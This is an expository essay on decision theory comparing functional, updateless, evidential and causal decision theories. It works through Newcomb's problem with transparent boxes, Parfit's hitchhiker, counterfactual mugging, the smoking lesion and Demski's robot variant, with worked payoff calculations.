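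In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, the agent also never conditions her probabilities on what she observes. Her observation determines only which variable she sets, namely her function's output on that observation. She then looks for the best output for that input, as in Dai's first version. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a formalization in which agents choose among policies, and that the difference affects some problems with several agents but none in their paper. In that form, FDT and UDT differ little in substance.

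### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and box A contains $1,000. The predictor, who is still right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full and must decide whether to take only box B or both boxes.

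When the box is transparent and full, EDT and CDT agents both two-box. Once they have updated on seeing the money, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 to them and one-boxing $1,000,000. The EDT agent one-boxed in the opaque version because doing so was evidence that the box was full, but now she can see the contents, so her choice gives her no further evidence about them.

An FDT or UDT agent judges her response to seeing a full box by its results across all the cases. Suppose she would take both boxes if box B were empty.

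1. If she one-boxes on a full box, the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and fills box B, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time she finds box B empty and takes the $1,000. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
2. If she two-boxes on a full box, the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The other 1% of the time she finds the million and takes everything. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

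She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million. The full list of policies confirms that she was right to assume she would take both boxes if box B were empty:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only box B | $10,010 |

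Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict, but the formula they print for this problem doesn't match their reasoning. It has the agent set her output for a full box and also condition on having seen one. She would then ignore every case in which box B is empty, compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and take both boxes. Their general formula has no such condition, and their explanation of the sum includes the empty cases, so the extra condition must be a mistake. They also don't specify the probability, q, that the agent takes both boxes when she sees that box B is empty. One-boxing on a full box is worth $990,000 + q × $10, and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + q × $990. They print the $10,010 as "$110,00". Setting q to 1 gives the figures above.

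The reasoning in the corrected calculation is strange. The agent can see a million dollars, yet when she supposes that she takes both boxes, she assigns a 99% probability to the million not being there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, pointing out that an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million will find the box empty 99 times out of 100.

They also acknowledge that most people think the rational choice here is to take both boxes. Schwarz agrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*, because the agent is then guaranteed $1,000 more, although he accepts that nearly all the people who irrationally take one box end up with a million. Some people who aren't FDT supporters share the opposite intuition. Schwarz writes on his blog that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT agents do. Many of them agreed that their argument also supported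 one-boxing with transparent boxes, since a commitment to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to supply the million. He finds this argument most convincing if the agent knows in advance that she will face the problem.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

People's intuitions are often different in a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, should she pay?

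An EDT or CDT agent who has arrived safely gains nothing by paying. If she is clever enough to foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. An FDT or UDT agent compares the two policies from the start:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Paying is better by $979,010, the same margin by which one-boxing beat two-boxing with transparent boxes. The margins match because subtracting $1,001,000 from each payoff in the box problem gives the hitchhiker's payoffs, assuming that the agent takes both boxes when box B is empty. Being driven to the city corresponds to finding box B full, and handing over $1,000 corresponds to leaving $1,000 behind.

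Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions which favour paying the driver but taking both boxes are too sensitive to presentation to be worth much. They suggest that people think mainly of dying in the desert in one story and of leaving money behind in the other, and that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. The last suggestion helps two-boxers as much as it helps FDT. If gratitude explains why people want to pay the driver, a two-boxer can say that the agent has a moral reason to pay but no self-interested one. Because the problems are equivalent, people must treat them alike as far as self-interest goes, but the equivalence doesn't settle which intuition they should give up.

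### Counterfactual mugging

In both of these problems, the agent who keeps to the policy usually gets the larger benefit herself, either the million or reaching the city alive. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduces a problem in which she gets nothing. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict her decisions, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks her for $100.

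Nesov calculated what a policy of paying is worth before the toss:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing. He then ruled out the obvious ways the agent could profit from paying. She will never meet Omega again. She heard about the game only after the toss, so she could not bind herself beforehand, for example by signing a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. He also asked readers to suppose that the coin was deterministic, so that there is no sizeable set of parallel worlds in which it landed heads and someone like her collected the prize.

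EDT and CDT agents keep the $100 because they give heads a probability of zero once they know the coin landed tails. An agent who considers every place where her decision function is computed will also keep it if she updates first, because the prediction that could have earned her $10,000 matters only if the coin lands heads. A UDT agent pays because she gives heads and tails the same weight after hearing the result as she did before. *Another Attempt to Explain UDT* (2010), a forum post, sums up this attitude as "You're all your copies at once."

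The same structure can arise without a superhuman predictor. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a high or low card, which she may show to her opponent, and she does not want him to think it is high. If the card is low, she is tempted to show it. But if her policy is to show low cards, an opponent who knows this can infer that a hidden card is high. Suppose the cards are equally likely and Alice loses p² dollars when her opponent assigns probability p to her card being high. If she always hides her card, p stays at 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those and a dollar on each high card, an average of 50 cents. Always hiding is therefore the better policy, even though she could avoid the 25-cent loss on a low card by showing it.

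### Should she honour a bargain she never made?

An EDT or CDT agent would agree to pay Omega if asked before the coin toss, but refuses once the coin lands tails. The Less Wrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* therefore describes both theories as dynamically inconsistent in this case. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the consistency principle that a plan is rational to choose if and only if the agent could rationally carry out each step when she came to it. EDT and CDT agents would choose a plan that includes paying on tails, but would not carry out that step.

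EDT and CDT agents would precommit to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. Precommitting takes foresight and may cost money, while an FDT agent gets the same results simply by acting as she would have precommitted to act.

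They also argue from the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, since she can always ignore it. An EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knows about the blindfold and predicts what she will do while wearing it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. If she looks, she takes both boxes whatever she sees and expects only $11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. An FDT agent has no use for it, because she can see the million and still leave the $1,000. FDT protects her only against harm that comes through her own choices. If the predictor fined people for looking, an FDT agent would want a blindfold too.

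Both arguments concern what an agent should want before she knows which situation she is in. The obvious reply is that she now knows the coin landed tails, that nothing she does will bring her $10,000, and that she never promised Omega anything. Before the toss, she would have benefited from a disposition to pay or a contract to do so, but she signed no contract and gains nothing by acting as if she had. The same reply applies when the agent can see the million, and in a case known as Bomb, an agent who keeps to the best prior policy dies.

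One commenter on Nesov's post offered a more familiar version of the bargain. A company has printed 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, with a prize of $10,000, and only two remain, one of which must win. You are out when the sellers call, so a neighbour buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owed him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But other commenters pointed out that you have a lasting relationship with your neighbour and want to encourage such favours. He might also have given the prize even to someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Without the relationship and the hope of future favours, the only reason left to repay him is that the ticket was a good bet at the time, and the sceptic already denies that this is a reason to pay now.

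A symmetrical version of the mugging seems more favourable to UDT, but it gives an agent no separate reason to decline to update. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and it then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one who always refuses gains nothing. An agent could update on the coin and still pay, as long as she thinks the same reasoning settles what she does on heads and on tails. The example supports counting every place where that reasoning occurs.

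### Which prior?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), another forum post, asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's sum comes from. Let h be the agent's prior probability of heads. Paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, which is positive when h is above about 0.0099. An agent who starts from her opinion before the toss should pay. One who starts from her opinion a moment after hearing the result has h = 0 and should refuse, even if she follows the UDT formula exactly. Whether the formula recommends paying therefore depends on the choice of starting point.

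The prior matters even more when the agent might meet other beings. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p, and otherwise Omega, who tosses the coin as before. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should choose to pay only if p is below about 33%.

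A UDT agent who has just met Omega cannot dismiss No-mega on that ground, because that would mean updating on the meeting. She has to rely on how likely she thought each being was beforehand, and few people have a settled opinion about that. If her prior gave No-mega much more weight than Omega, she must refuse Omega for the sake of a reward from a being she knows she has not met. An updating agent can correct a bad prior as evidence comes in. A UDT agent's policy can include learning from evidence, as the urn example shows, but her original weights still determine how much each possible world counts.

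Dai's formulation suggests one way to accept this. He gave the algorithm preferences over how a set of programs should run, and remarked that in simple cases probabilities and utilities can together represent these preferences. On this reading, the weight on the heads world partly expresses how much the agent cares about that world, so an agent who cares equally about both worlds has a reason to pay on tails. This makes paying easier to understand, but it gives no reason to pay to an agent who cares only about the world she finds herself in.

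### Declining to learn arithmetic

Demski and Garrabrant call UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but add that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An idealised Bayesian agent meets this condition because its prior already covers all the possibilities. The condition fails for anyone who has to work things out as she goes along, as in mathematics.

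Suppose that Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of the coin. It would have paid $10,000 if the digit were even, and it asks for $100 because the digit is odd. Before doing the calculation, the agent thinks odd and even equally likely, so paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Afterwards, she knows that the digit is odd. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but the digit could never have been even, so to pay she must disregard a mathematical fact as well as new evidence.

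She can't set aside all of mathematics, because she needs it to calculate each policy's consequences. Her prior therefore has to include some mathematical results, while she treats others as observations to ignore, and the UDT formula doesn't specify which. The usual Bayesian prior gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Under that prior, the digit is certain to be odd, so she should refuse. To get the same answer as in the coin version, she needs a prior that leaves this digit uncertain but is reliable enough about everything else for her to work out the consequences of paying.

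It is also hard to know when to settle on a policy. If she does so after very little thought, she may misjudge its consequences, but if she thinks for longer, she may calculate the digit along the way and lose the uncertainty that made paying look worthwhile. In 2009 Dai called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem and used a mathematical intuition subroutine as a placeholder for a solution.

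## What do functional and updateless theories say about the smoking lesion?

An FDT agent who loves smoking will smoke. Unlike the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the cancer does not depend on the output of her decision function. The lesion causes cancer by a physical process that does not involve working out what she will decide. She therefore gives cancer the same probability whether she supposes that her function outputs "smoke" or "refrain", and she chooses to smoke because smoking is worth an extra $1,000.

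Yudkowsky and Soares give this informal argument early in their paper, but it doesn't explain how the lesion affects an FDT agent's choice. The lesion is supposed to make people smoke, yet an FDT agent does whatever her decision function outputs. If the lesion had no influence on which function she runs, FDT agents with the lesion would smoke no more often than those without it. In the paper's formal treatment, the lesion influences the decision through the agent's desires.

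### Two sets of desires

In the formal version, a person with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and a person without it values smoking at −$1. Their utility functions are otherwise the same. The agent's decision procedure calculates with her utility function, but she cannot inspect it and does not know which of the two she has.

Yudkowsky and Soares count the same procedure with different goals as a different decision function, so there are two functions that might control her act. Write F₁ for the output of the function that goes with loving smoking and F₂ for the output of the other. Her graph has these arrows:

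Lesion → Cancer → Payoff

Lesion → Act → Payoff

F₁ → Act

F₂ → Act

The agent's act equals F₁ if she has the lesion and F₂ if she doesn't. No arrow leads from F₁ or F₂ to the lesion or the cancer.

Suppose that she does in fact love smoking, so she is computing F₁. Let p be the probability she gives to having the lesion, and q the probability she gives to F₂ being "smoke". With the lesion she has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, which is worth $10,000. Without it she has a 99% chance, worth $990,000. She sets F₁ to each act in turn:

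Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The sums differ only in the first term, and smoking is worth p × $1,000 more. For example, if p is 0.2 and q is 0, smoking is worth $794,200 and refraining is worth $794,000.

The factor p appears because the agent is choosing the output of F₁, which, for all she knows, may not be the function that controls her act. If she has the lesion, setting F₁ to "smoke" makes her smoke. If she doesn't, F₂ determines what she does and F₁ makes no difference. A CDT agent, who sets the act itself, prefers smoking by the full $1,000. The FDT agent's margin is smaller, but positive for any p above zero.

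An agent without the lesion makes the corresponding calculation for F₂. Smoking costs her $1 and F₂ controls her act with probability 1 − p, so she prefers refraining by (1 − p) × $1. The correct value of q is therefore 0, as Yudkowsky and Soares remark, although the smoker doesn't need to know this. Among FDT agents, then, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, so smoking is perfectly correlated with the lesion. An agent who follows the whole argument can foresee that if she finds herself smoking, she has the lesion and will probably die of cancer. She doesn't count this terrible news against smoking, because on her graph a different output would not have removed the lesion.

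The term q × $1,000 covers a case in which the agent has no lesion and smokes. Smoking is counted as worth $1,000 there, even though a person without the lesion dislikes it, because the agent evaluates every case by her actual desires, even cases in which she would have had different ones. Here the term appears in both sums and cancels out.

### Changing the desires

Suppose first that the agent knows whether she loves smoking. In this model only people with the lesion love smoking, so an agent who knows that she loves it knows that she has the lesion, and p is 1. Smoking is worth $11,000 to her and refraining $10,000, so she smokes. An agent who knows that she dislikes smoking refrains and saves $1. FDT's answer stays the same, but the problem no longer separates the theories, because an EDT agent with the same self-knowledge would make the same choices, as the tickle defence holds.

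Suppose the agent is still ignorant, but people without the lesion value smoking at $1 instead of −$1. Both sets of desires then lead to smoking, so F₂ is also "smoke" and q is 1. With p at 0.2, smoking is worth $795,000 to the person who loves it and refraining is worth $794,800, so the margin is still $200. But every FDT agent now smokes, so smoking is no evidence of the lesion. If she has read that smokers get more cancer, those cancer figures must come from people who don't use FDT.

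Both calculations treat F₁ and F₂ as separate facts, so supposing a different F₁ does not change F₂. This assumption could be questioned, since the two functions run the same procedure on slightly different goals. If the agent instead thinks they would always give the same output, then setting F₁ to "smoke" also sets F₂ to "smoke", and her output controls her act whether or not she has the lesion. Judged by the desires of someone who loves smoking, the margin rises from p × $1,000 to $1,000. The verdict is the same however closely the two functions are linked, because neither has an arrow to the cancer.

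### Conditioning on the output

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that some functional decision theorists hope for. An agent following it would condition on the statement that her function outputs a given act, instead of intervening. Yudkowsky and Soares do not adopt this version because nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works when the statement is logically false, as all but one of these statements would be.

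Even if someone supplied the definition, whether the evidential version refrains, as EDT does, would depend on what exactly the agent conditions on. Suppose you have an unmarked calculator that either multiplies 678 by 987 or adds them. You learn nothing about the calculator from the fact that the product is 669,186, but if you find out that the calculator shows 669,186, you know that it multiplies.

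The agent with the lesion is in a similar position. F₁ is the output of a fully specified function, and it is the same whether or not she computes it. On the graph above, F₁ has no arrows leading into it and is independent of the lesion. Conditioning on "F₁ is 'smoke'" therefore leaves the probability of the lesion at p, just as the intervention did. Smoking has the higher expected utility by the same margin, so she smokes.

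"The function I am running outputs 'smoke'" is a different statement, because it bears on which function she is running. Suppose that p is 0.2 and that, partway through her deliberation, she is 90% confident that F₁ is "smoke" and, independently, 90% confident that F₂ is "refrain". The probability that she has the lesion given that her own function outputs "smoke" is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

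Given that it outputs "refrain", the probability is under 0.03. For someone who loves smoking, smoking is then worth about $312,500 and refraining about $963,500, so she refrains. Moving from acts to functions does not help her, because "whichever function I am running" provides the same evidence about the lesion as the act did.

An evidential version of FDT could thus recommend smoking if the agent identifies her function by its content. But she would need to know which content to use, and an agent who knew that she was computing F₁ would already know that she loves smoking, from which she could infer that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by having the procedure intervene on the right variable without the agent knowing which one it is.

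### How a UDT agent compares policies

Declining to update makes no difference by itself here, because the agent observes nothing that bears on the lesion. Her choice depends on whether she reads the "if" in "if my algorithm implemented this policy" as an intervention or as a condition.

Dai's model of the world as a program supports smoking. A program for the smoking lesion would set at random whether the agent has the lesion, run her algorithm S to determine whether she smokes, and then use only the lesion to determine whether she gets cancer. This last step doesn't run S or anything equivalent to it, so S's output can't affect whether she gets cancer.

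The program still needs some way for the lesion to affect smoking. One option is to make the agent's desires part of the input to S. A policy then assigns an act to each set of desires. If she values each history by the desires she has in it, the four policies have these values when p is 0.2:

| If she loves smoking | If she dislikes it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Refrain | $794,200.00 |
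| Smoke | Smoke | $794,199.20 |
| Refrain | Refrain | $794,000.00 |
| Refrain | Smoke | $793,999.20 |

She adopts the top policy and smokes if she turns out to love smoking. Intervening and conditioning give the same result here. People with and without the lesion run the same algorithm and arrive at the same policy, so she learns nothing about her own health from finding out which policy it is. The lesion affects only which line of the policy she acts on.

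The other option is to build the desires into the algorithm, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, so that the lesion determines which of two algorithms she runs. If she compares policies by intervention, she still smokes. If she conditions on what "my algorithm" chooses, the choice is evidence about which algorithm she has, and she may refrain. An agent built exactly to Dai's design would avoid this problem, because Dai gave the algorithm access to its own source code, and the agent could learn its desires by reading it.

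*Did EDT get it right all along*, a forum post defending EDT, suggests another reason a UDT agent might refrain from smoking. The post is mainly about a being that builds agents to choose one way or the other, but the discussion below it extends to the lesion. Suppose the lesion fixed the act outright, so that everyone who had it smoked and nobody else did. An algorithm that outputs "refrain" could then never run in a person with the lesion. One commenter, writing about the post's main case, described such a choice as choosing which world to inhabit. The post's author replied that a UDT agent might refrain from smoking for the same reason, in which case UDT might be equivalent to an updateless form of EDT.

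Whether this is a reason to refrain depends on whose payoffs the agent counts. If she cares only about people who run her algorithm, refraining means that all of them are healthy. If she cares equally about everyone who might be in her position, she should be indifferent, since the same number of people have the lesion and the same number smoke whatever she chooses. The argument also requires that nobody with the lesion could refrain. But in the two-function model, a person with the lesion would refrain if F₁ were "refrain", and would still have the lesion.

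According to *Did EDT get it right all along*, Dai considered a problem devised by Caspar Oesterheld in which a predictor looks at the agent's genes instead of modelling her. Dai argued that if the predictor had first studied which genes go with which decision algorithms, UDT agents could commit to taking one box. The study would then find that their genes go with one-boxing, and the predictor would fill the box. The genes would serve as an indirect model of the algorithm. The same strategy fails against cancer. Even if all UDT agents committed to not smoking, and a study then found that their lesions go with not smoking, the lesions would still cause cancer.

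### Robots that do not know what they want

The disagreement between intervening and conditioning is clearest when agents are designed not to know their own utility functions. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, another forum post, tries to repair the smoking lesion as an argument for causal reasoning. A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. One type values smoking at 10 and the other at −1, and both value being destroyed at −100. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an act. The first module has no information about the utility function and cannot observe what the second module does.

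A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes, since smoking has no effect on who is on the list. The post assumes that each robot following EDT occasionally acts at random, so there are always some that smoke. Smoke-lovers would all want to smoke if they smoked no more often than the rest, because smoking would then be no evidence of being on the list. But if they all smoked, it would be nearly conclusive evidence, and they would all want to stop. Their smoking rate therefore settles in between, and a commenter's formula puts it at one and a half times the others' rate, which is still almost never. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's probability of being on the list from 50% to 60%. This increase lowers expected utility by 10 units, exactly what a smoke-lover gains from smoking.

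In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an agent is "updateless" if it uses CDT or EDT once, as soon as it comes into existence, to choose a permanent policy. The post contends that this does not help the EDT robots, because a robot that has observed nothing about its desires has no earlier position, with less information, from which to plan. Updateless CDT therefore smokes and updateless EDT does not.

Commenters questioned how much this proves. One argued that the two updateless theories coincide for any agent that knows its internal state just before it decides, because that state already includes any information its choice could reveal. Another objected that a smoke-lover gives some probability to being the other type but still values that possibility as a smoke-lover would, the same oddity noted above in the FDT calculations. If each robot valued each possibility by the desires it would have in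 that case, all of them would calculate −45.5 for smoking and −50 for refraining. They would then all smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of anything. The post concedes that the robots are badly designed and that its conclusion may depend on the particular kind of ignorance they have.

The commenter who objected to the arithmetic also changed the payoffs so that CDT seems to go wrong. A smoke-lover now gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if not, while refraining is worth 0 either way. The other type always hates smoking. Every smoke-lover is on the list, so it would get 10 from smoking. A CDT smoke-lover thinks it has an even chance of being on the list, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so it expects 10 from smoking and smokes.

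FDT agrees with EDT here because of the factor p. On the two-function graph, the smoke-lover's output controls its act only if it is a smoke-lover, and in that case it is on the list. Smoking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 more than refraining. In the original lesion problem, p only shrank the margin, but here it reverses CDT's verdict. Another commenter thought that CDT was right to refrain, and compared the robot to someone offered a sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones, who should leave it alone because she has no idea which she is. On that view, FDT acts on information that the agent doesn't have in the story. An FDT theorist can reply that the agent doesn't need to know its type, because it only asks what would follow if this particular function gave a different output.

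## Is the smoking lesion a fair test of evidential reasoning?

An EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. If she already had that evidence from another source, she would have no reason to refrain. The tickle defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells (1984), builds on this point. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, so once an agent notices that she wants to smoke (the "tickle"), smoking may give her no further evidence that she has the lesion.

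### What the urge to smoke already reveals

Imagine 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the lesion. Of the 200 with the lesion, 180 feel an urge to smoke, as do 120 of the 800 without it. Suppose that 75% of people who feel the urge smoke, and 5% of those who don't feel it. These shares are the same with or without the lesion, because we assume it influences smoking only through the urge.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
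|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 225 | 135 (60%) | 75 | 45 (60%) |
| Don't feel it | 35 | 1 (3%) | 665 | 19 (3%) |
| Everyone | 260 | 136 (52%) | 740 | 64 (9%) |

An agent who ignores her urge can use only the bottom row. She has a 52% chance of having the lesion if she smokes and a 9% chance if she refrains. With the stakes and cancer rates of the original problem, smoking is worth about $478,400 to her and refraining about $905,200, so as an EDT agent she refrains.

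Once she notices the urge, she can use the top row instead. Her chance of having the lesion is then 60% whether she smokes or not. Statisticians say that the urge "screens off" the lesion from the act. Smoking is worth $403,000 and refraining $402,000, so she smokes. Noticing the urge was still bad news, because it raised her probability of having the lesion from 20% to 60%, but she got that news before she chose and can't undo it by refraining.

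The defence fails if the lesion affects smoking in some other way that the agent can't detect. Suppose it also weakens self-control, so that 80% of people with both the lesion and the urge smoke, compared with 70% of people with the urge alone. Among people who feel the urge, 63% of smokers then have the lesion, against 50% of non-smokers. An EDT agent would again refrain from smoking, since at these stakes a gap of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough to deter her. For the defence to work, she would also need to know how strong her self-control is.

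A comment on the forum post *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* describes the difficulty in general terms. An EDT agent would like to condition on everything that influences her decision. If she can't observe some of those influences by introspection, she doesn't know their values and has no real reason to ignore what her act reveals about them.

### Would she still refrain once she had decided to?

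The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known form of EDT, added a test in 1983: whether a choice is ratifiable. A choice is ratifiable if an agent who had decided on it would still think it at least as good as the alternatives. To check, she supposes that she has made the decision, takes account of the evidence this gives her, and compares carrying the decision out with doing something else at the last minute.

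Take an agent who has only the bottom row of the table to go by. Suppose that the lesion is correlated with what people decide, and that a last-minute change of course is no further evidence about it. Her expected payoffs are:

| | She then refrains | She then smokes |
|---|---|---|
| She has decided to refrain | $905,200 | $906,200 |
| She has decided to smoke | $477,400 | $478,400 |

Ordinary EDT values refraining at $905,200 and smoking at $478,400, so it recommends refraining. Jeffrey's test instead compares the two figures within each row. Smoking is worth $1,000 more in both rows, so only a decision to smoke is ratifiable. An agent who applies this test smokes without having to notice any urge.

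The ratifiability test rules out taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the agent's decision but not a last-minute change. An agent who has decided to take one box then expects $990,000 from doing so and $991,000 from taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that both the tickle defence and ratification can produce a version of EDT that smokes and two-boxes. For the tickle defence, this depends on how much the agent knows about herself. Everyone in Newcomb's problem wants the money, so an agent who notices only that she wants it learns nothing about the prediction, and taking only the opaque box is still evidence that it is full. If she can also foresee what she will decide, her choice no longer gives her that evidence.

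### Whom do the statistics describe?

Huw Price and Arif Ahmed have defended EDT by questioning whether medical problems of this kind could easily arise. Schwarz, who favours CDT, finds their arguments convincing and writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the problems would have to be "highly unusual". The correlation between smoking and the lesion comes from other people, few of whom were thinking about lesions when they chose to smoke. For the problem to arise, an agent's own smoking must be a sign of the lesion given everything she knows about herself, including that she is weighing up this correlation.

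Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They agree with Eells that the problem, once fully specified, is contrived, because the agents have to choose without knowing their own desires. They also object that if the agent lives in a population of EDT agents, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion and her statistics are false. For the statistics to be true, she would have to live, without knowing it, among people who use a different decision procedure. They call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

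The population objection can go further. Like the robots that don't know what they want, EDT agents who knew the statistics but not their own desires would settle at a smoking rate where the pleasure of smoking exactly offset the bad news. At that rate, the lesion would be only about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than non-smokers. The strong correlation in the story therefore can't arise among these agents, though it can among CDT or FDT agents, who smoke if and only if they love smoking.

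This defence doesn't justify an EDT agent in ignoring the injury figures for jumping off cliffs, even if everyone who has ever jumped followed some other theory. Given what she knows about falling, jumping makes injury very likely whatever her motives. No fact about her motives therefore screens off the injury from the jump, whereas her desire to smoke does screen off the lesion from smoking. She can draw this distinction using conditional probabilities alone, as long as she knows enough about herself.

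In the forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a writer who had used the smoking lesion to show that EDT gives a wrong answer decided that a different case would probably work better.

### Demski's robots

Abram Demski wrote *Smoking Lesion Steelman* in 2017 to repair the case. He considered the usual version ill-posed, because people with the lesion are more likely to smoke in the story but would not be if they followed EDT. His version has robots that don't know their own desires, so they can't use the tickle defence. Their statistics are accurate because they come from the robots' own behaviour.

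One commenter worked out this behaviour for any mix of the two types and checked the results with a short simulation. Let n be the proportion of smoke-lovers. When n is below 0.9, smoke-lovers that follow EDT smoke only slightly more often than the other robots do by accident, by a factor of:

1 + 1 ÷ (9n − 10n²)

When n is above 0.9, a proportion 10 − 9/n of the smoke-lovers smoke deliberately. If 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, for example, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke. In both ranges, a robot that smokes is 10 percentage points more likely to be on the hunter's list than one that refrains, which is just enough to cancel a smoke-lover's gain from smoking.

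The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. A smoke-lover that refrains ends up with −100, while one that follows CDT smokes and ends up with −90. Demski's example therefore shows that EDT can leave an agent worse off even when its statistics are correct.

Demski suggests an explanation he finds at least plausible. CDT and EDT would agree for an ideal agent, which could condition on every input to its decision. Real agents often can't, so EDT goes wrong. CDT corrects the error by cutting the connections that the missing information would have screened off.

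The altered payoffs in the comments, under which a smoke-lover benefits from smoking only if it is on the list, are a problem for this explanation, because CDT then ignores information that the robot could have used. In reply, Demski proposed a rule that he called ad hoc. It compares each act with its alternative, using the beliefs that the act itself would justify, and chooses the act with the larger gain. With the original payoffs, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking and loses 10 by refraining, so it smokes. With the altered payoffs, the rule favours refraining, although Demski thought it favoured smoking by 10 to 0. A robot that refrains is probably not on the list and would have lost 90 by smoking, so refraining gains 90, not 0.

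The tickle defence is available again once a robot can observe any part of its own calculation. When its decision module calculates that smoking is worth an extra 10 units, it produces the information that the belief module lacks. One commenter pointed out that a person in the robot's place might feel slight pleasure at the thought of smoking and treat that feeling as evidence about her own desires. A robot that could do the same would know that it was a smoke-lover, and smoking would give it no further evidence about the list.

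Jeffrey's ratification test gives the right answer even without introspection. Whatever a smoke-lover supposes it has decided, and however likely that makes it to be on the list, smoking is worth 10 more than not smoking. So the example defeats the tickle defence only by removing information that most people have, and it does not defeat ratification. Demski defends the design as a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. People do misjudge what they want, but it is less clear that they often remain unaware of a desire while using it to calculate what to do.

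### Cosmic rays and bad expectations

Yudkowsky and Soares trace EDT's errors to how an EDT agent imagines acting differently. She keeps every correlation between her act and the world, including those with no mechanism behind them. They begin with an agent choosing between $1 and $100. If she is certain she will take the $1, they argue, she can't condition on taking the $100, so EDT has her take the $1.

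In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that this follows. The argument seems to assume that an act with probability zero has an undefined expected utility, and that any number is greater than an undefined value. He replies that many theorists, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have rejected the first assumption and that the second isn't plausible. If he is right, certainty that she will take the $1 does not make it the act that EDT recommends. The same goes for Newcomb's problem, where Yudkowsky and Soares say an EDT agent takes both boxes if she is certain that she will.

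They designed the cosmic ray problem to make the same criticism without relying on certainty. An agent must choose between $1 and $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An EDT agent may believe that she almost always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. She then expects taking the $100 to mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because the ray does not depend on their choice.

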